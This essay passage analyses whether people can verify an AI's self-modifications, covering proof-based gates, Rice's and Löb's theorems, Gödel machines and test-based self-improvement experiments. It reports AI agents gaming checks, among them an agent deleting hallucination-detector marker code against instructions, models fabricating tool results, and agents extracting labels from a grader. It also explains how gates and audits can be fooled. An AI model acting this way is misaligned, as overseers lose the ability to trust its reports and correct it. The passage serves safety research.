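The AI can still choose to fail. An AI that can prove all of 20 theorems can decide which proofs to supply, and so produce any of 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns of answers. If people choose their next question based on the last answer, the AI can influence where their research goes. They can reduce this risk by fixing the list of questions in advance, or by comparing several AIs to see whether one is holding back.

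Bob mainly objects that the box is now useless. It could settle the Riemann hypothesis, but that would not save the world. Bob is part of MIRI, an AI safety research institute, and thinks such a box would have advanced its field by a week or a month, because most of the work is thinking of the theorems. If the AI also suggests theorems, it can again influence people in many ways.

A later proposal makes the box more useful with *interactive proofs*, in which the verifier asks the AI random questions and cross-checks the answers. Suppose the owners want a program of at most 1,000 bits that meets some specification. The AI can prove that one exists by producing it. An ordinary proof that none exists might be impossibly long, but an interactive proof can convince a verifier with modest computing power. Once the owners can trust both yes and no answers, they can extract a program one bit at a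 time. They find the shortest length that works, then ask whether any program of that length starts with 0, and so on. This takes about a thousand questions in all.

The answers lead to exactly one program, the shortest that meets the specification, with ties broken alphabetically. This improves on letting the AI pick, because the AI can no longer choose a program with a hidden purpose from the thousands that meet the specification. The AI can still refuse to answer, and answering may take too much work even for a very capable AI. The program may also do unintended harm if the specification has a gap.

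Bob underrates what people can do with theorems. A commenter compared the box to an excellent SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chips and software. Google's machine-checked quantum circuits are also useful designs with exact specifications. But Bob is right about skills that have no specification, such as choosing research directions.

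### Verified code in an unverified world

Metz's *After reinventing maths, can AI fix software bugs?* describes several start-ups that use AI to write Lean proofs that ordinary software behaves as intended. Clark Barrett of Stanford, who co-founded one of them, hopes to do in hours or days what takes experts years. But even a verified program may behave unexpectedly, because designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use it.

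An experiment with a file-compression program called lean-zip shows what a proof can and can't do. Its developers had proved that decompressing a file always gives back the original. *who watches the watchers* reports that a Claude agent attacked a version of the program over a weekend, with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. It also found a way to disable the program through the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified.

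Neither bug contradicts the proof. A proof about a program covers only the program as written in Lean. To apply it to the program as it runs, users also have to trust the compiler, the runtime, the operating system and the hardware. Developers can verify more of these layers, as the seL4 team did for an operating system kernel, but each layer needs its own specification.

### What tools can prove about a network

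Non-AI verifiers can also prove some facts about neural networks without explaining how the networks work. A typical specification is that no small change to a particular image will change the network's label for it. The verifier calculates the range of values each unit could take over all permitted inputs, layer by layer, until it has a range for the output.

For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose values it adds together. The output is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. A simple verifier bounds each unit between 0 and 1 and proves only that the output is at most 2. If the specification sets a limit of 1.5, this verifier, which is sound but not complete, rejects the network even though the network meets the limit.

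The verifier can do better by splitting the problem into two cases. When x is positive, the second unit is 0 and the output is at most 1. When x is negative, the first unit is 0 and the same limit holds, so the verifier can now accept the network. But each unit that might be either on or off can double the number of cases, and 100 such units could require 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. The best tools avoid most of this work by calculating tighter ranges and splitting only where they have to. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verification tools since 2020, mostly on networks for jobs such as recognising images or controlling vehicles. These networks are much smaller than leading language models.

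More efficient verification tools would still need a specification. People can define a small change to an image by limiting how much each pixel may change, but they have no such definition of a picture of a pedestrian. A proof that a network gives the same answer when the pixels of one photograph change slightly therefore does not show that it will recognise pedestrians in other photographs.

### Proofs about a model of the world

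The most ambitious plan for using proofs to guard against physical and social harms is *guaranteed safe AI*, which David Dalrymple and co-authors, including Tegmark, Omohundro and Barrett, set out in 2024. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The same year, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop the necessary tools.

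A warehouse robot, for example, must stop before it hits someone standing in its way. It moves at 2 metres per second and takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the world model includes the assumption that its brakes slow it by at least 2 metres per second every second. It therefore travels 0.2 metres while reacting and at most 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre while braking, or at most 1.2 metres in total. A verifier can use this to prove that the robot will always stop in time if it reacts to people 1.5 metres away.

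Critics object that such a proof covers only a model of the world. If spilled oil makes the brakes half as effective, the robot needs 2.2 metres to stop and hits the person. The proof is still valid, but one of its assumptions is false, and no proof checker can detect that.

Proponents reply that a world model can be inexact as long as it is cautious. If it allows for oil on the floor, the verifier will reject the original plan and accept one in which the robot travels at 1.6 metres per second. The owners can also monitor whether the assumptions hold. If the brakes perform worse than the model allows, a simpler controller can take over and slow the robot to a crawl. Engineers already rely on imperfect models and safety margins to build bridges and aircraft, and writing a formal proof at least requires them to list their assumptions.

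This is a good answer for robots and power grids, where people know the relevant physics and can measure when something is off, although it reduces performance somewhat and a monitor may detect a problem too late. It is much less convincing for an AI that advises millions of people, because nobody has a cautious model of how those people will react or an exact definition of manipulation. Proponents can respond by limiting guaranteed systems to jobs people know how to model. Self-improvement makes this harder, since each gain in ability may let the AI affect the world in ways the old model left out. Somebody then has to extend the model and check it again.

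## Can a gate accept every good self-modification and no bad one?

Even with a perfect specification of a good change to an AI, no program can accept every possible good change, reject every bad one and always reach a verdict, however fast the computer. This limit applies even to a gate that reads all the code, whereas Scrivens's limits on statistical gates apply to gates that receive only a summary of each change.

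### Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. Running a program won't always show which kind it is, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish.

Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to nearly every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's behavior, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide in every case whether a given program has it. For example, no program can always tell whether another program sorts every list correctly. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100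 lines, which a computer can easily check.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard proof, which can be illustrated with sorting. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program sorts every list. To find out whether some program M finishes on an input w, write a new program that runs M on w, ignores the result, and then sorts its own list with a routine known to be correct. The new program sorts every list if M finishes on w, and sorts nothing if M runs forever. Checking the new program would therefore show whether M finishes on w. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every program and input, so the checker cannot exist.

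### A program that waits for the verdict

Rice's theorem shows that every gate makes mistakes, but it does not identify a specific one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build, for any given gate, a change that the gate misjudges. In the paper, a program scores 1 if it finishes and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Replacing program p with program q is an improvement if q scores higher. The gate V examines both programs and always answers "accept" or "reject".

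Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Let q be a program that does the following on input 0:

1. Run V on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If V accepts, output 0.
3. If V rejects, output 1.

If V accepts the proposal, q scores 0, so V has accepted a change that improves nothing. If V rejects it, q scores 1, so V has rejected a real improvement. Since V always gives an answer, it must be either unsound or incomplete.

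To run V on its own code, q needs a copy of that code. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can have one.

The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behavior and is higher for some program than for another. Examples are a success rate on a benchmark and a robot's average reward. Given two programs with different scores, q can imitate the worse one if V accepts and the better one if V rejects.

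Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but they also prove a version for an easier job. The gate receives a program that generates a list of proposals, and may read its code. It only has to return one improvement if the list contains any, rather than judge every proposal. To defeat the gate, they build a generator whose first proposal scores 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise. Every other proposal is p again. The gate therefore gains nothing by picking the first proposal, and misses the only improvement if it picks anything else. They have formalised these theorems in Lean.

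### Secret gates and random gates

An AI must know or predict what the gate will do to write q, so the owners might keep the gate secret. That helps against a particular AI, but q exists whether or not anyone finds it, so the gate still isn't both sound and complete. Secrecy also weakens over time, because each accepted or rejected change gives the AI some information about the gate. A gate that stores past proposals has the same limit, because some change defeats it in each state it can be in.

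Letting the gate flip coins does not help, even though q cannot predict them. Suppose the gate flips at most ten coins and only has to be right with probability 2/3 on each change. An ordinary program could run the gate on all 1,024 possible sequences and accept the change if at least half of them lead to acceptance. Since at least two-thirds of the sequences give the right verdict, this program would never be wrong, but no such program can exist. The same argument works if the number of flips varies from change to change, as long as the gate finishes on every sequence.

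Moser and colleagues note that the construction of q fails if the AI generates its proposals with no information about the gate. This condition is hard to meet because a self-improving AI learns from which of its changes the gate accepts.

### What a time limit restores

The guarantee holds again if the owners count only answers that arrive within T steps, consider at most B proposals, and limit the time for generating each one. The gate can then run the current program and every proposal for T steps each, and return the first proposal that scores higher than the current program. This search always finishes, never returns a proposal that scores the same or lower, and always finds a higher-scoring one if one is among the proposals generated in time.

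The gate is now right to reject the program q. To run the gate, q needs more than T steps, because the gate runs other programs for up to T steps each, so q runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can differ for each change, provided the gate can calculate them in advance. Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that act in an environment, but only if the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, a fixed number of steps and limited computing time per step, and if the gate can calculate exactly how the environment will respond. These conditions could hold for a board game but not for an office.

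These guarantees cover only the limited score. Moser and colleagues show how this score can mislead the owners over a series of updates. In an example with six tasks, the original program solves all six correctly but takes slightly too long on each, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 6. Each update makes the program fast on one more task and wrong on another.

| Version | Fast and right | Slow and right | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
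|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | tasks 1–6 | none | 0 | 6 |
| First update | task 1 | tasks 2–5 | task 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Second update | tasks 1–2 | tasks 3–4 | tasks 5–6 | 2 | 4 |
| Third update | tasks 1–3 | none | tasks 4–6 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that makes no mistakes about the measured score will accept all three updates, because it can't detect correct answers that arrive after the deadline. The example doesn't require deception or a program that refers to itself.

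Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally retesting with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. They leave open how much damage an AI could do by adapting its changes to the schedule of these tests. In this example, a remedy that takes less computation would also work. The gate could record "ran out of time" separately from "wrong" and reject any update that changes a result from "ran out of time" to "wrong". It would then reject all three updates, along with some good ones.

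### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

Another option is to keep soundness and give up completeness. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a self-improving AI designed on this principle. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its starting code, what is known about its environment, and the utility u it should maximise, such as its expected future reward.

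The search can extend a proof only in a few fixed ways, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of logic to earlier steps, so every step it adds is valid. The machine rewrites itself only when it has proved a statement of the form

u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep the current code and go on searching).

The right-hand side includes everything the machine might do if it waited, such as finding an even better rewrite tomorrow. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting, and Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal in this sense. The machine can prove this without calculating either utility, for example by showing that doubling the speed of a subroutine will save far more time over the machine's lifetime than the switch will take.

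This gate is sound if the axioms are true. As with the warehouse robot, a false axiom about the environment can lead to harm despite a valid proof. The gate is also part of the AI. A Gödel machine may rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher, so it has no external verifier.

Moser and colleagues explain why any gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. A program could list every change the gate would accept by going through all possible proofs in order of length. But no program can list all the real improvements and nothing else. For a change to be an improvement under their simple score, the old program must score 0, and some programs score 0 because they run forever. A program that could list all the programs that run forever could be used to solve the halting problem. If the gate missed only a finite number of improvements, such as 50, a programmer could add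 them to the list of accepted changes and get a complete list of improvements, which no program can produce.

Schmidhuber accepted from the start that his Gödel machine must ignore improvements it can't prove. He replied that people can't do much without a proof either, and that Rice's theorem concerns infinite sets of inputs, while a real machine encounters only finitely many events in its lifetime. The first reply goes too far, because people often improve AI systems by trying something and measuring the result, without proving anything. Nobody knows how to write axioms that could be used to prove that a new set of training data will make a model better at research. The later Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests instead of proof.

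### Löb's theorem

An AI that approves its successors by proof faces a separate difficulty, even when the changes look safe. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies AIs that approve the construction of very similar AIs, which approve others in turn, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

An AI that runs a reactor might take an action only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. Suppose it is considering whether to hand over to a faster version that follows the same rule and uses the same T. If it could predict everything the faster version would do, it would hardly need a successor, so it has to reason about the successor in more general terms. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* compares this to how people could not predict Deep Blue's moves but had good reason to believe that it was trying to win. The term "Vingean" comes from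 the novelist Vernor Vinge. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, wanted an AI's reasoning about its future versions to be reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent.

The reactor AI might reason, "Whatever action my successor takes, it will have proved in T that the action is safe. Anything T proves is true. So the action will be safe." The second sentence causes the trouble. Write □S for "T proves S". For each action, with S as the statement that the action is safe, the AI needs to prove □S → S, that if T proves S, then S is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that

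if T proves □S → S, then T proves S.

So T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if T already proves S. If T could prove this for every statement of the form "this action is safe," it would prove that every action is safe, including draining the coolant.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as q does. Assume that T proves □S → S, and let L be the sentence "If T proves L, then S." The argument inside T then goes like this:

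1. Suppose T proves L.
2. T can also prove that it proves L, since checking a proof is mechanical.
3. L and the fact that T proves L together imply S, so T proves S.
4. By the assumption □S → S, S is true.

These steps show that if T proves L, then S holds. L means the same thing, so T has proved L. T can also prove that L is provable in T, and S follows.

If S is a false statement such as 0 = 1, Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, which is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

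An AI that relies on this kind of proof may therefore be unable to justify "even obviously safe rewrites", as MIRI puts it. Careless attempts to avoid this obstacle can cause a different failure, which Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an AI has to press a button at some point, and each version trusts the next to make sure that it happens. Every version then seems to have a good reason to wait, so none of them ever presses the button.

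### Borrowing a stronger system

One way around the obstacle is to give the first AI a stronger system, T₁, which is T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. An AI that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T. But by the same method, that successor can approve only an AI that uses a system weaker than T. If the first AI starts with T₅, which adds such an assumption five times, it can begin a chain of five successors, the last of which uses T. Each successor may be faster than its predecessor but can prove less.

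Other researchers change the AI or its logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second AI prove theorems but not act, or limiting which parts of its own code an AI may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way, and offers two that remain consistent.

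An external verifier avoids the shrinking chain because the AI doesn't replace the verifier. If the owners believe that everything T proves is true, they can give their gate the system T₁. The gate can then approve a successor that acts only on proofs in T. It can approve any number of later successors by the same reasoning, because they all still use T and the gate still uses T₁.

The gate can also ask for a proof of each action and check it. Löb's theorem prevents the AI from proving that all of T's proofs are trustworthy, but a checker can still accept a particular proof. If the successor proves in T that opening a valve is safe, the gate can check the proof and reach the same conclusion.

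The owners still have to accept T₁ without a proof from within T₁. Con-leche's consistency proof likewise rests on an unproved assumption. If the owners later want to replace the gate with a more powerful one, they have to decide whether to trust that one too.

### Christiano's doubts

Paul Christiano, who helped to refine the work on tiling agents and later founded ARC, doubts that this problem matters much for safety. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he argues that a capable AI would estimate the value of having a successor from evidence, as it would any other quantity. People trust their own reasoning to the extent that it has worked before, without an axiom that it is correct, and they change their minds when they learn something new. An AI could likewise treat its successor's judgments as strong but fallible evidence, as a person treats the views of a wise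 colleague.

Later theory gives this view some support. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers estimates that further arguments can revise, and finds that Löb's theorem does not seem to stop a system of such estimates from trusting itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that this obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. They also prove that certain agents would never strictly prefer to modify themselves. These agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever choice an agent would have wanted to commit to in advance.

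The theorems rest on strong assumptions, such as that the world rewards or punishes an agent only for what it does, not for how it thinks. One theorem also requires that the agent's separate choices never work against its best overall plan. Demski and colleagues say that in this case the agent's trust in itself comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good. They also say that such theorems are a long way from giving much practical advice.

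Christiano also questions whether each change needs extreme confidence. Ten improvements of 30% each would multiply the AI's original ability by more than 13, and by then its new research would have made the old design obsolete, so he thinks people should plan for perhaps tens of important changes rather than billions. Older versions can also watch newer ones at work. The most worrying mistake would subtly change an AI's goal while leaving its behavior almost exactly as intended, and he thinks programmers are unlikely to make it by accident. Bugs are hardest to deal with when an adversary is looking for them, and he thinks there is generally no adversary in AI design.

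He makes a good case that Löb's theorem need not stop an AI from improving itself sensibly. But his argument assumes an AI that shares its owners' values and makes estimates as well as they do, and people want external verification because they can't be sure they have such an AI. His point about adversaries is also doubtful, because selecting an AI for passing a gate has much the same effect as an adversary's search for bugs.

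### Programs designed for checking

All the results about gates concern arbitrary programs, but engineers can refuse any program that comes without a proof. They can also require a programming language in which every loop has a limit set in advance, so that every program finishes. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular sorting routine works. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), whose research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* includes Vingean reflection, also called program verification "absolutely crucial" for very reliable programs. They left it out of the agenda mainly because many other people were already working on it.

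The program q illustrates how little a strict gate may lose. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1, so the gate has missed an improvement. But a one-line program that just outputs 1 gets the same score, and any sensible gate would accept it. An AI whose useful change is hard to verify can often rewrite the change to make it easier to verify.

This isn't always possible. For any sound proof system, there are jobs that some program always completes, but the system cannot prove that any particular program always does so. The known examples mostly involve numbers that grow extremely fast, and it is hard to see why an AI would need to calculate them.

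The main obstacle to verifying neural networks is also practical rather than logical. A network with a fixed number of layers and a limit on input length always stops after a limited number of calculations, so a checker could in principle run it on every input. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to check. Shorter proofs depend on understanding the network, which is hard even for tiny networks.

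The objection is therefore right about the theorems. A designer can build a sound gate that always reaches a verdict, and the improvements it rejects may not matter. This approach is already practical for ordinary code. For learned skills, the theorems give little indication of how much improvement a strict gate would block, which depends on how many of the useful changes an AI can put into a form the gate accepts.

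### Is verifiably safe general AI impossible?

Gumbau Mezquita draws a much stronger conclusion from the same mathematics, that an AI cannot be both truly general and verifiably safe as it changes. The argument is that no algorithm can tell from an AI's certified safety today whether it will still be safe after its next self-modification. A certificate could therefore last only for an AI whose behavior has stopped changing, which Gumbau Mezquita calls narrow.

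The theorem behind this claim assumes that the AI's way of modifying itself turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, so it doesn't apply to the designs that engineers would try to build. For example, a robot might have a fixed outer program that limits its speed, so that its learned part could keep changing forever without breaking the speed limit.

Even with the assumption, the conclusion doesn't always follow. In one of the paper's examples, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and each modification removes the answers to every input except 0. Anyone who knows that the current version is safe can tell that the next one won't be. The theorem shows only that no algorithm can answer a broader question, which also covers programs that were unsafe to begin with. With some other ways of modifying programs, nobody can predict whether safety will last.

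Gumbau Mezquita also proves that an AI can fool any bounded verifier at every stage, where a bounded verifier is one that checks only a program's behavior on a finite number of inputs. The proof constructs a program that behaves correctly on every input the verifier examines and incorrectly on all the others. The result applies to test suites but doesn't cover proof checkers, which don't rely on running the program on sample inputs.

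Gumbau Mezquita also responds to Melo and co-authors, who argued in 2025 that restricting AI to machines that always halt removes the undecidability. The reply is that a complete check of one finite machine says nothing about the other machines it might turn into, and that no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds across all finite configurations. This is correct, but a gate only has to check one new version at a time. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a new version may act before the check is finished. A gate prevents this by making the new version wait, though this slows the process. The stronger objection is that even one finite machine can take far too long to check.

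This disagreement narrows considerably when the paper turns to engineering. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can avoid the theorem by restricting which changes an AI may make, and that requiring proofs keeps checking fast but blocks some safe actions. Gumbau Mezquita also says that no general theorem can settle whether a particular AI will ever exploit the gap in its verifier, because that depends on the AI.

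### When a person makes the decision

None of these theorems limits a gate that asks a person, because they apply only to automatic procedures. Moser and colleagues see this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automatic loop. But the theorems are not evidence that a person would decide correctly. The proof that V fails also applies to any reviewer whose decisions a program can predict. An AI with such a program could replace V with the prediction in step 1 of q, and the reviewer would then either accept a useless change or reject a good one.

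## What happens when tests decide which self-modifications are kept?

Most self-improving AIs built so far try a change, run some tests, and keep the change if the scores are good enough, without relying on a proof or a person's judgment. How well this works depends on who writes the tests and how much the AI can learn from them.

### Agents that write their own tests

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, gave language models two files to improve, a weak program for playing an Atari video game and a set of tests for it. In each of ten rounds, the model read the latest test results and both files, then rewrote the files. The tests scored the program from 0 to 1. The researchers also ran the final program through 30 full games that the model never saw, with slightly different controls that, for example, sometimes repeated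 the previous action.

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, random play scores 1.7 and the human reference score is 30.5. GPT-5.5's final programs scored a perfect 1.00 on its own tests but averaged only 7.4 in the hidden games. Across seven models and five games, all 35 combinations ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, yet 15 played worse than random moves, and six got the lowest possible score at Pong.

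Some models never found a good strategy, and others found one but then overwrote it. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program scored 17.6 in the hidden games, fell to 7.5, rose to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its score on the model's own tests stayed at almost 1.00. A mismatch like this can arise without dishonesty if the model builds the same mistaken idea about how the ball moves into both the program and the tests.

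Stricter rules for the model's tests did not reliably help. One rule let the model change its tests only by strengthening them, and another required each new program to beat a trivial program. Each rule lowered the average Breakout score for four of six models.

Guo and colleagues give a general reason to expect trouble. Suppose a gate decides using only evidence that the model can see, and let D be the largest difference between harmless and harmful changes in the probability of any event in that evidence. Acceptance by the gate is one such event, so harmless changes can be at most D more likely to pass than harmful ones. It follows that

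P(reject a harmless change) + P(accept a harmful change) ≥ 1 − D.

If the model's own tests give almost the same results for both kinds of change (D = 0.1), the error rates add up to at least 90%. An outside test helps only if its results differ more between the two kinds.

### A sealed audit

The researchers then added an audit that compares each new program with the current one. The owners set the audit games in advance so that the model cannot choose easy ones. The model has no access to the games or the scores, so it cannot adapt to them. It receives only the decision to accept or reject its change, because a numerical score could become a new target. If the new program does clearly worse, the system discards it and its tests and restores the previous version.

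With the audit, the average Breakout score rose for all six models tested. GPT-5.5's doubled to 15.2, half the human reference, and Gemini-3-Flash's rose from 7.9 to 30.0. In 12 comparisons on three other games, the audited programs did better in nine, the same in two and worse in one.

Each Breakout average covers only three runs, which varied widely. The published averages and ranges imply that GPT-5.5's worst audited run scored about 10 at most, while its best unaudited run scored at least 10. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro averaged 35.1 with the audit, but its best and worst runs were 52 points apart. The size of the benefit for any one model is therefore very uncertain. The evidence that the audit helps at all is more convincing, because all six averages rose with it, which would happen by chance only one time in 64 if the audit made no difference.

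Keeping audit scores secret from the models also seems to matter. When the researchers told the models their scores, the average fell for five of the six and stayed the same for the other. Doubao's average fell from 35.1 to 12.7.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the test being external. In a smaller comparison, four models each got the same number of attempts under every condition. They averaged 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with a gate that used their own tests and could restore the old version, and 15.4 with the sealed audit. Most of that gain came from being able to restore the old version. In the main Breakout experiment, however, four of the five models with results for both conditions scored more than twice as high with the sealed audit as with the self-written gate.

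The audit also makes mistakes. In one run it accepted a program whose audit score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2, although its score in the final hidden games had fallen from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, so the program stayed at 13.8. The rule also tolerates small losses relative to the current version, and these can add up. If the tolerance were 5%, ten accepted losses of that size would leave the program with about 60% of its original score. Comparing each candidate with the best version so far would prevent this drift.

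### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs in Schmidhuber's design with programming tests. The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and a short program that lets it run commands and edit files. An agent chosen as a parent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its own code. The model's weights never change, so a reviewer can read every edit.

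Each new agent first tries ten programming tasks, and the most promising agents go on to as many as 200. An agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. This rule is much looser than Guo and colleagues' audit, and it helped. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their own parents, and a strict rule would have rejected both. When choosing parents, the system favors agents with high scores and few offspring. The agents cannot edit the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive.

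After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. Some improvements were simple. The original agent had to overwrite a whole file to change one line, but a descendant gained a tool for replacing a single piece of text. Another descendant made several attempts at each task and used a model to choose the best one.

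Results on a second benchmark, Polyglot, suggest how selection can inflate a score. The best agent improved from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that the search used, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some of the difference is probably luck, because picking a top scorer favors agents that happened to do well on the tasks used to pick them.

Most of the improvement was real, though. The best agent from the SWE-bench search solved 28.9% of Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its development, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. Its new code also helped a newer model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

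Zhang and colleagues then tried to use the system to fix a different fault. In long sessions, the language model sometimes typed out a command and its supposed result without running anything. In one case, the made-up result showed six tests passing. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's program mark every real tool use with special text. If the markers also appeared in the model's own writing, the model was imitating a tool.

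One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means, such as deleting supposed output from tools that had not run. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model still made up results, but the detector could no longer catch them. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. It happened even though the detector's code was hidden from the agents, and such gaming was more common when the code was visible. Anyone reading the edit could see what had happened, but a search that relied on the score would have ranked this agent first.

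### Claude agents doing alignment research

In 2026 Anthropic tried the same approach on research into making AI safer. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked Claude agents to find better ways of training a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker one. They measured success by

(trained model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model),

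where each term is a test score. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 in five more days. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000.

The agents could send their answers to an outside grading program as often as they liked. They worked out correct labels by changing one yes-or-no answer at a time and watching whether the score went up. They also tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to work best. On maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, and on coding problems they ran the code instead of training a model to judge it. The researchers had foreseen none of this. Limiting submissions stopped it only when the limit was very low, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

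The researchers took two methods that the agents had found using chat data and applied them to maths and coding. The best one worked on both, while the other worked on maths but failed on coding. When they used another of the top methods to train Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they hadn't got good enough judgments from the model, so a better attempt might produce a larger gain.

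A follow-up in August was harder to game. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 agents reduce ten faults in small models, including deception and a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes. For each fault, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers kept one more hidden from them. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0 instead of the 60% an ordinary average would give. They also rejected methods that damaged general skills, and had a separate Claude monitor read each method's code before it ran.

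The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. On the hidden benchmarks, the top method beat the original model for all ten faults, and the gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The result did not generalise when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, which is good evidence for using several different tests.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet's best data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Sonnet optimised for the same automated audit that produced these figures, so the comparison may overstate the quality of its data.

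The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, and only one reached the top three for its fault. The monitors were also Claude models and may have missed some cheating. Chen and colleagues also point out that agents have nothing to work towards when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. More generally, models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret.

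### How long does a hidden test last?

Each verdict from a hidden test gives an AI some information about the test, and it is possible to calculate how quickly this wears the test out. Suppose the owners have n independent test cases, each scored from 0 to 1, and the AI learns only whether they accept or reject each candidate. Its first candidate cannot depend on the test. Its second can depend on one reply, so there are two possibilities, and for its third there are four. The candidates that receive the first k replies therefore come from a collection of at most

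1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1

possibilities. The AI's method of searching determines this whole collection before anyone looks at the test cases. (If the AI makes random choices, one can imagine it making them all at the start.)

For any single candidate in the collection, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, says that its test score will differ from its true average by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). The probability that this happens to at least one of fewer than 2ᵏ candidates is less than 2ᵏ times as large. Setting 2ᵏ · 2e^(−2nε²) equal to 0.05 and solving for ε gives

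ε = √((k ln 2 + ln 40) / 2n).

With 95% confidence, every score is within ε of its true value. For n = 1,000 test cases, ε is about 0.07 after 10 replies and 0.19 after 100. After 1,000 replies it is 0.59, which guarantees almost nothing. Keeping ε at 0.07 for 100 replies would take nearly 7,000 cases. The number of cases has to grow in proportion to the number of replies, so an AI that continually proposes changes would need a very large test set.

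A test becomes unreliable with reuse about ten times as fast if it returns numerical scores instead of accept-or-reject replies. A thousand pass-or-fail cases can produce 1,001 different scores, so one score can carry as much information as ten accept-or-reject replies. This extra information may help explain why revealing the audit scores hurt Guo and colleagues' models, and it made it possible for Anthropic's agents to extract labels from a grading program.

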